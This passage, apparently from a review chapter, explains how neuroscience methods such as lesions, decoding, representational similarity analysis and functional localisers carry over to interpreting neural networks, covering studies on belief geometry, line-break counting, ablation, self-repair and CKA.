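Here η lists the current probability of each hidden state, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while producing the symbol x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new values, and dividing by it makes them total 1.

Beliefs contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. In the example, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either "01" or "10". The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A model that kept only its next-digit prediction would treat the two cases the same and predict later digits less accurately.

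Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a process with three hidden states. An observer's possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct probabilities of the three states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

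A second process had 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol predictions. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). But this geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers. That is weaker evidence than the fractal, because no component of the transformer reads every layer at once.

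Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the model performs these updates. Their processes were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention might carry out part of the updating. Exact updating depends on the order of the symbols, but an attention head adds a separate contribution from each earlier token. A formula with this restriction predicts a different shape from exact updating, and for some versions of the process that shape closely matches the one found inside the network. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the evidence is still a comparison of shapes.

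*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds an intervention on transformers trained on interacting agents, for which the correct beliefs can again be calculated exactly. The researchers edit the network's representation of a belief and compare the effect with several baselines, including an unrelated edit. Such an experiment can distinguish a belief the network uses from one an outside observer can only decode.

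### Counting characters on a curve

In Anthropic's character-counting study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized commercial model, predicts when a line of text will end. Language models have to make this prediction because much of the text they learn from has lines of limited width. The task is hard because the tokens a model receives don't indicate how many characters they contain. The researchers used text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

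Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far in the line. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. They compare the features with place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The comparison is an analogy. They found the features with a dictionary method related to sparse autoencoders, and that method did not come from research on place cells.

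The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Within them, the counts lay in order along a twisting curve, even though a linear probe could predict the count very accurately (R² = 0.985). On a straight line, the 150 positions would either be crowded together or need very large activations at one end.

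A curve also makes it easier to compare two numbers. Imagine a circle on which each character takes up 2°. A count of 42 is at 84° and a line width of 50 is at 100°. If an attention head turns the count forward by 16°, the two directions match, which indicates that eight characters remain. At a count of 30 they would be 24° apart, and their similarity would fall only from 1 to 0.91. The real curve has more dimensions, which allow sharper distinctions. Haiku has several heads that make this kind of turn by different amounts. One of them gives nearly the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases.

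The model also has to compute whether the next word will fit on the line. Near the end of the network, it represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

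Gurnee and colleagues offer much stronger causal evidence than the 2024 work on beliefs. Removing the six-dimensional space from an early layer greatly harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. They also found that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most other pairs of characters did not have this effect.

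The curve describes the same representation as the features more simply, but the team needed the features to find it. They had first tried probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Counting is also an easier case to study, because researchers can calculate the right answer for every token and put the answers in order. It is unclear how they would do that for most of what a language model represents.

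*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looks for the same behaviour in models that outsiders can inspect. It reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks, and that automatic descriptions of features can miss their role in tracking position. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem. They saw dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only by testing them on specially made text.

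### Layers and loops as time

Several groups have since returned to studying how activations move through the layers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) borrows openly from computational neuroscience. It measures the length and curvature of the paths that a transformer's activations take, and whether those paths converge. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a separate linear rule for each topic to the changes between layers. These methods describe how activations move, but on their own they can't show that the motion produces the model's answer.

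Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated the Jacobian at every layer of three language models. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation. That figure is weak evidence about training, because a random matrix of the same size would have about 99%. The product of the layers' Jacobians, which describes how a small change at the start of the network affects the end, is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, about seven directions out of 4,096 dominated the outcome. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from 326 before training to about 42 after it, so training created much of the bottleneck.

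They also altered the Jacobians, keeping the eigenvalues but removing the part that lets one direction feed into another. In Llama, this raised the number of dominant directions from about 7 to 45. The result helps explain the bottleneck in the linear approximation, but they did not edit the running model, so it doesn't show how the bottleneck affects the model's output.

Other work tries to use the path to judge a model's reasoning. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found no fixed measure of motion that worked across models and datasets, although a trained classifier could use the motion to recognise valid reasoning. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that motion between layers isn't enough to identify the computation, so it also uses the activations' positions at selected layers. A successful classifier shows that the path contains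 information about errors, which could be useful for monitoring even if the path doesn't cause them. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites Sussillo and Barak but finds that reasoning paths oscillate instead of flowing smoothly to attractors. It attributes the oscillation to the architecture, which alternates attention with layers of ordinary neurons.

Fixed-point analysis suits "looped" models better than ordinary transformers because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and so follow a fixed rule from step to step. They can also take more steps on a hard problem without needing more weights. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that looped models reach a fixed point for the great majority of tokens, and introduces models that solve for that point directly. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes a different design, which uses convergence as a signal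 to stop.

When a loop contains several layers, each layer may settle at a different point, so the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a randomly weighted network, so finding fixed points is not enough to show that a model learned to compute with them. The paper offers better evidence from a controlled experiment on stability, in which models with stable dynamics behaved more predictably when run for extra loops.

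## Lesions, ablations and compensation

Researchers have to interfere with a pattern of activity to find out whether behaviour depends on it. The oldest such method for brains is the lesion study, in which an experimenter or doctor looks for abilities impaired by damage to part of the brain. *A robust role for motor cortex* traces this tradition to Paul Broca, whose early studies located articulate speech in one region of the cerebral hemispheres.

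### What a lesion can show

Suppose damage to region A lowers a patient's score at naming objects from 95% to 60% but leaves face recognition at 95%. Region A may be needed only for naming, or naming may be the harder task, so that damage almost anywhere would affect it first. The second explanation becomes unlikely if another patient, with damage to region B, can name objects but can't recognise faces. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different tissue, but it doesn't show what either region computes. Lesions can also mislead, even in a system as well understood as a microprocessor.

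Cutting or burning tissue also destroys nerve fibres that only pass through it, so the deficit may come from disrupting the areas those fibres connect. Some toxins avoid this problem by killing the cells and sparing the fibres. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a lesion that spreads too far makes the region seem more important than it is, while one that is too small may leave enough tissue to support the behaviour.

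Silencing a brain region temporarily and damaging it permanently can lead to opposite conclusions about its role. In zebra finches, Otchy and co-workers (2015) found that silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, whereas birds with a permanent lesion there soon recovered. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that silencing the region disturbed a second area downstream, and that the lesioned birds could sing again once this area had adjusted its activity. From the silencing experiment alone, researchers would have overestimated the first region's role. Neuroscientists call this role permissive, meaning that other areas need the region's activity to work normally but the region doesn't direct the behaviour.

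In a mouse experiment by Li and co-workers (2016), silencing one side of the motor cortex led to an underestimate of its importance, because the other side restored the plan for the coming movement. The other hemisphere may not be the only source of this recovery. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that preparatory activity in the cortex recovered even after the experimenters disrupted it through both sides of the cerebellum. The control of eye movements is similarly redundant. According to *Methods matter*, an animal that permanently loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus has only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, but losing both causes a lasting deficit.

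### Choosing what to put in a component's place

In an artificial network, later layers still need a number from an ablated component, so the researcher has to choose one. Suppose a component outputs 5 when the next word should be "Mary" and 3 when it should be "John", with an average of 4. A later neuron subtracts 4, so it normally gets +1 for Mary and −1 for John. On a Mary prompt, the main options are:

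| Method | Replacement | Later neuron gets | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | 4, its average | 0 | Does the model need what this component conveys about this input? |
| Resample ablation | 5 or 3, from a random prompt | +1 or −1 | Does it matter that the value came from this input? |
| Activation patching | 3, from a chosen John prompt | −1 | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts? |

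Zero ablation here pushes the model towards "John" four times as hard as a real John prompt would, so the result isn't neutral. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy in practice and suggested that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. The song region may have presented a similar problem, if the downstream area needed its steady input more than any information it carried.

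A mean depends on the examples that go into it. Wang and colleagues were studying how a model avoids repeating a name, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. This removed the information about repetition but kept the grammar. Resampling avoids choosing an average, but the result varies with the prompt drawn, so researchers usually repeat the resampling. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that does the least harm to the model's performance, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

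All these methods can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. The later neuron in the example never receives −4 from a real sentence. Values that are normal individually can also form an impossible combination. If the values of two components always match, replacing one with its value from another prompt breaks the match. The network was not trained on such states, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

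*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that replacing activations with either zeros or means takes a model too far from activations it could really have, which favours swapping in activations from other inputs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, in image networks, replacing units with their means did more damage than replacing them with zeros. This may be because ReLU units often output zero, so zeros are a normal input for later layers.

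### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test the common assumption that a highly selective neuron must be important. They adapted their measure of selectivity from systems neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that is active only for cats scores 1.

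They set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became at classifying new images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, but nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

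The index measures selectivity for whole classes, not for features. A curve detector might score low, however precisely it responds to curves, because many kinds of object have them. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this gap, but they found similar results when they repeated the tests with a measure that counts a unit's information about several classes.

Redundancy is a more serious problem, because several units may do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, although removing them one at a time had not. Overall accuracy can also hide damage. In another study, removing selective units made a network worse at some classes and better at others, so overall accuracy often hardly changed.

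Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of the units. In one network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

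Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network under this penalty kept its selectivity in directions spread across many units. They searched for the most selective directions and found that these had become less selective too. This is much better evidence than single ablations that a network can classify images without highly class-selective units. Such units may still be useful in networks that do learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that they matter in the first stages of learning, and ablating language-selective units damages some language models.

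### Two components that do the same job

Ablating a single component can fail to reveal its role if another component does the same job. For example, if components A and B each output 1 when the answer should be "Mary", and component C produces that answer whenever A + B is at least 1, then ablating only A or only B leaves the answer unchanged.

| Removed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
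| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each single ablation has no effect, but removing both abolishes the behaviour. Someone who tested the components separately would conclude that neither mattered.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this as an OR gate and recommends patching in the other direction. The researcher starts with a prompt for which A, B and C are all 0, then copies in A's value from the Mary prompt. C becomes 1, which reveals A's role, and the same test works for B. If C needed both inputs, as in an AND gate, ablating either one would reveal its role but copying in either value alone would not, so testing in both directions can find components that testing in one would miss.

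Neither direction finds a dormant backup. Suppose B outputs 1 only when the answer is "Mary" and A outputs 0. In the intact model A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so removing B or copying its 0 into another run changes nothing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a component like B can look identical to an irrelevant one on every measurement of that component in the intact model. The researcher therefore has to remove A before testing B.

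Ablation and patching can also give different results for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching any one component can reverse a decision even when ablating any one does not. For example, suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score, and a negative total means "no". Ablating either one removes some of the evidence for "no" but leaves the total at −0.5, so the decision stays the same. If each component contributes +1 on the contrasting prompt, patching that value into one of them replaces its evidence for "no" with evidence for "yes", which raises the total to +0.5 and reverses the decision.

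### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They described a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others steer attention away from that name, so that three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

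They measured performance by the difference between the model's scores, or logits, for the two names. When they ablated all three name movers, this difference fell by only 5%, which surprised them. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had compensated for much of the loss. In Gong and colleagues' version of the experiment, ablating the three heads lowered the difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

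Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the resulting logit differences. For some sets of heads, these were as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. So the circuit left out important parts of the computation, even though it included the backup heads.

Wang and colleagues (2022) suspected that GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when other attention heads are ablated, came from dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

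McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets every later layer respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation might also disrupt later layers. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 increased its contribution. Around the middle of the network, such changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

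This compensation happens within one pass through the model, with no change to its weights. The mouse experiment is a better comparison than the zebra finch's recovery, because the mouse's second hemisphere could already compensate. Retraining a model after ablation would be closer to the finch's recovery, which required the downstream area to adjust.

### Why the damage is smaller than expected

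"Self-repair" is the usual name for all such compensation, but a smaller drop than expected doesn't always mean that another component has taken over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between the drop in the correct word's logit expected from a head's direct effect and the drop they observed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

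Part of the effect comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model produces its answer. Suppose the correct word's logit is 10 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5. But if the stream also shrinks slightly, so that normalisation multiplies what remains by 1.02, the result is 9.69 and the loss is only 0.31, even though no other component has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this a rough guide.

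A second mechanism, called anti-erasure, involves neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution. If a head contributes 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the model loses 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that effect was strongest.

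This kind of opposition is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven families of open models, and that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the layer before it. The pattern emerged during training, so it isn't just a result of the architecture. It can't explain every case of self-repair, though, because it was absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers.

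Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a more general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal from those neurons in steps:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the second value minus the first. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. In the earlier Mary and John example, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and patching is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −4 on a Mary prompt but +4 on a John prompt, where it strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it.

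Ahmad and colleagues measured how the contributions of 81 downstream components changed with the dose. For 68 of them, the contribution roughly followed a sloping straight line between −1 and +1, and for 52 of those 68, it rose steadily as the original signal weakened. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a bend. The result suggests that these components were already responding to the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only made the relationship visible. It may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because the dose produced by a given ablation method varies from prompt to prompt.

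The main evidence comes from one simple task, and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The relationship also stops being linear at larger doses, which zero ablation can produce. But on the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that could respond to the intervention followed the same rule, so the name "backup" may be misleading for some of them.

### Remedies and their reliability

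Researchers can account for redundancy by removing components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, avoids testing every combination. The researcher removes a known set of components, then measures how much more damage ablating each remaining component causes than it did in the intact model.

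On GPT-2 small, this ranking identified the eight backup name movers with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The high score is partly expected, because Wang and colleagues had also chosen those heads for their influence after the name movers were removed. A more independent test removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't compensate. Holding them there lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

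The evidence is weaker in 12 other tests. The method's rankings agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of them, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. The method also needs a known set of important components to start from, and a researcher using single ablations might have missed these.

Other remedies try to keep the network closer to its normal state. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding normalisation fixed, patching only particular paths between components, or avoiding zero ablation. Gong and colleagues raised their AUC from 0.941 to 0.983 by holding normalisation fixed. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with a different replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reruns its main zero-ablation tests using means instead of zeros.

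Even a patch that produces the expected answer can be misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that a patch may work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, although researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines interventions that push activations away from their normal states. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, this divergence is common but sometimes harmless, and an existing remedy reduces it overall without targeting the harmful part. The 2026 paper therefore uses cases with known harmful interventions to check whether a warning method detects them.

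## Methods from brain imaging: decoding, similarity analysis and localisers

Researchers can't ablate part of a healthy person's brain, so much of what they know about human cognition comes from scanners that only record. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many cells. Most methods for analysing these recordings need only a table with a row of numbers for each stimulus, and the activations of a neural network layer can be arranged in the same way.

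### Decoding and linear probes

To decode brain scans, a researcher might show someone pictures of faces and houses, record the pattern of voxel activity in a brain region for each picture, and train a classifier to tell face patterns from house patterns. If the classifier does better than chance on new scans, the region contains information about the category. A linear probe applies the same method to the activations of a neural network layer. It computes a weighted sum, w · x + b, and might output "plural" if the result is positive and "singular" if it is negative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers.

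A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second outputs 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. If the next layer takes input only from the second neuron, a probe on the first will identify plurals perfectly, but the network's classification of the review won't depend on whether the subject is plural.

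Two studies from 2021 found this gap in real language models, as Hu and colleagues recount. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. They removed a property from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The simplest way to remove one direction is:

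x′ = x − (w · x)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If x = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · x = 2.6 and x′ = (1.44, −1.08). The weighted sum for x′ is zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. Another probe might still detect the property in a different direction, so the researcher repeats the process until new probes fail.

In brain imaging, as in interpretability, a classifier can decode information that the system may not use. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a classifier could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted how people categorised the object. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) cautions that later brain regions may not have access to everything a scanner measures, which may be one reason for this result.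 Access is less of an obstacle in a transformer's residual stream, but a component may still not use the information there.

Researchers now often follow a probe with an intervention. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used classifiers to select neurons in Llama-3 that carry information about parts of speech. Ablating the neurons selected for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For adverbs, the figures were 37% and 0.85%.

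Other neurons may also matter even when the selected ones pass this test. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a five-step protocol for checking such claims and applies it to neurons that an earlier study had linked to false answers. That study used sparse probing, which limits a probe to a few neurons. The neurons came from groups with highly correlated activations, and the selection was only moderately stable across resamples of the data. This would be expected if several neurons carry nearly the same signal, because a sparse probe's selection among them would be somewhat arbitrary.

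### Representational similarity analysis and CKA

Decoding tests for one property at a time. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to compare whole systems, such as a human brain and a monkey's, or a brain and an artificial network. Voxels have no obvious counterparts among artificial neurons, so RSA measures the distances between responses within each system and compares those distances across systems. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain that these distances show which distinctions a system emphasises.

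The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and, for each system, tabulates how much its responses to each pair of stimuli differ. The score is the correlation between the two tables. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, for example, uses 50 natural images, which give 1,225 pairs, and a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the differences. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application, in which Kriegeskorte and co-workers compared fMRI scans of people with single-cell recordings from monkeys as both looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

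Machine-learning researchers often use a close relative called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its usual, linear form is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two systems' activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and reordering the neurons, rotating the axes or multiplying all of one system's activations by the same number doesn't change it. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA detected similarities that several older measures missed between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

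Take two invented networks and three stimuli:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1, both networks | Neuron 2, network A | Neuron 2, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Car | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 separates animals from cars, and neuron 2 separates cats from dogs. The only difference is that neuron 2 is three times as strong in B. XᵀY has 6s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top of the fraction is 36 + 36 = 72. The bottom is √40 × √360 = 120, so CKA is 72/120 = 0.6.

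RSA gives a more extreme result. In A, the cat and dog are 2 apart, and the car is about 3.2 from each. In B, the cat and dog are 6 apart, and the car is about 4.2 from each. The closest pair in A is the most distant in B, so the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible. Yet the two networks will produce identical outputs if B's next layer gives neuron 2 a third of the weight that A's next layer does.

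RSA and CKA can also give a perfect score to networks that work differently. Two networks with identical activations score 1 on both measures, even if the next layer in one uses only neuron 1 to sort animals from cars, while the next layer in the other uses only neuron 2 to sort cats from dogs. Both measures compare activations but leave out the weights that the next layer applies to them, so they reveal little about mechanism.

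This problem extends beyond toy examples. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in deep linear networks, RSA reliably tracks function only when the type of solution permits just one similarity matrix. Otherwise, the score can change while the function stays the same. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks learned three tasks, including a memory task like Sussillo and Barak's. CKA grouped the networks by architecture, even though networks with different architectures often arranged their fixed points in the same way.

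Researchers can also change the scores deliberately. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that CKA can change a lot without much change in what a network does. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that began with two identical sets of activations and moved the activations for a single input in one set. CKA fell almost to zero, though the classes were as easy to separate as before. The same work produced CKA scores chosen in advance while hardly affecting function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong but irrelevant noise can also hide a match.

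High CKA scores can be equally misleading when there are many more neurons than stimuli. Random responses to any two stimuli are then nearly uncorrelated, so unrelated networks look similar. Two layers of 1,000 neurons filled with independent random numbers would score about 0.91 on 100 stimuli. Brain data often have this imbalance, and an unbiased version of CKA corrects for the resulting bias.

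In *Representational structure or task structure?* (2019), Cai, Schuck and colleagues found that the standard way of estimating activity patterns from fMRI also adds spurious structure to the similarity matrix used in RSA. RSA can also miss real differences. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) simulated pairs of brain areas and varied how similarly they responded to a stimulus, but the RSA scores did not change with it.

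Some of these faults can be fixed. *Contravariance Theory* describes a corrected CKA that gives a perfect score to networks computing the same function, under the theory's assumptions. But the correction requires information about a network's structure that a table of activations doesn't contain. There is also no clear replacement among other measures. The survey reports a benchmark of more than 20 similarity measures in which none was consistently best at tracking differences in behaviour. RSA and CKA are still useful for finding pairs of layers worth comparing more closely, as long as the closer comparison includes an intervention.

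### Functional localisers

A functional localiser finds the parts of a brain that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to a closely matched alternative. For language, researchers usually compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. The voxels that respond more to sentences form the person's language network. Researchers define the network separately for each person because its exact position varies.

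In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran this contrast on 18 language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, whereas a person in a scanner typically sees 96. For each unit in the output of each transformer block, they compared the size of the activations in the two conditions using Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

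Here m is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of stimuli in each condition. A unit that averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, has a t of about 8.8. The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest t values, which is about 1,310 of 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

They then ablated the selected units in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so without a random 1% of its units. Without the language units, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating just 0.125% of units had a large effect on three language benchmarks (0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units). Like the brain's language network, the selected units responded most to sentences, least to scrambled non-words, and at intermediate levels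 to real words without grammar and to grammatical sentences made of invented words.

The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard with easy arithmetic, and stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found evidence of specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for social inference in four.

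Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter control in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. In 11 language models and five vision-language models, they compared the effects of ablating the most active units, random units and the least active units. Ablating the most active units did not do significantly more damage than ablating the controls. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Units from the arithmetic localiser affected social reasoning more than units from the social localiser did. These results may be partly due to the stimuli, since the social localiser has only ten stories per condition. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also used least-active controls, in 20 models, and found better evidence that social reasoning and the interpretation of implied meaning share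 units that affect behaviour.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, questioned the language result. Some "outlier" neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them can ruin a model's performance on almost any task. If a localiser selected these neurons, zero ablation could produce the same deficits even in a model with no language network. This concern is realistic because *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies only three critical neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model.

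However, large activations alone don't raise t. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their standard deviation by 20, so the unit in the earlier example would still score 8.8. The test would select an outlier only if that unit responded consistently more strongly to sentences, which is possible.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) included a control that addresses the objection more directly. The researchers contrasted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. For each pattern, they ran the localiser on two separate halves of the data and found that 63–95% of the selected units were the same. They then took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what chance would give. If the test were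 just selecting outliers, the same units should have kept appearing whatever the labels.

Ablating the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. The gap between selected and random units shrank with larger ablations, probably because removing many units damages the model generally. In the 2025 preprint of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.17 points for selected units and 12.72 for random ones.

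### From active units to units that matter

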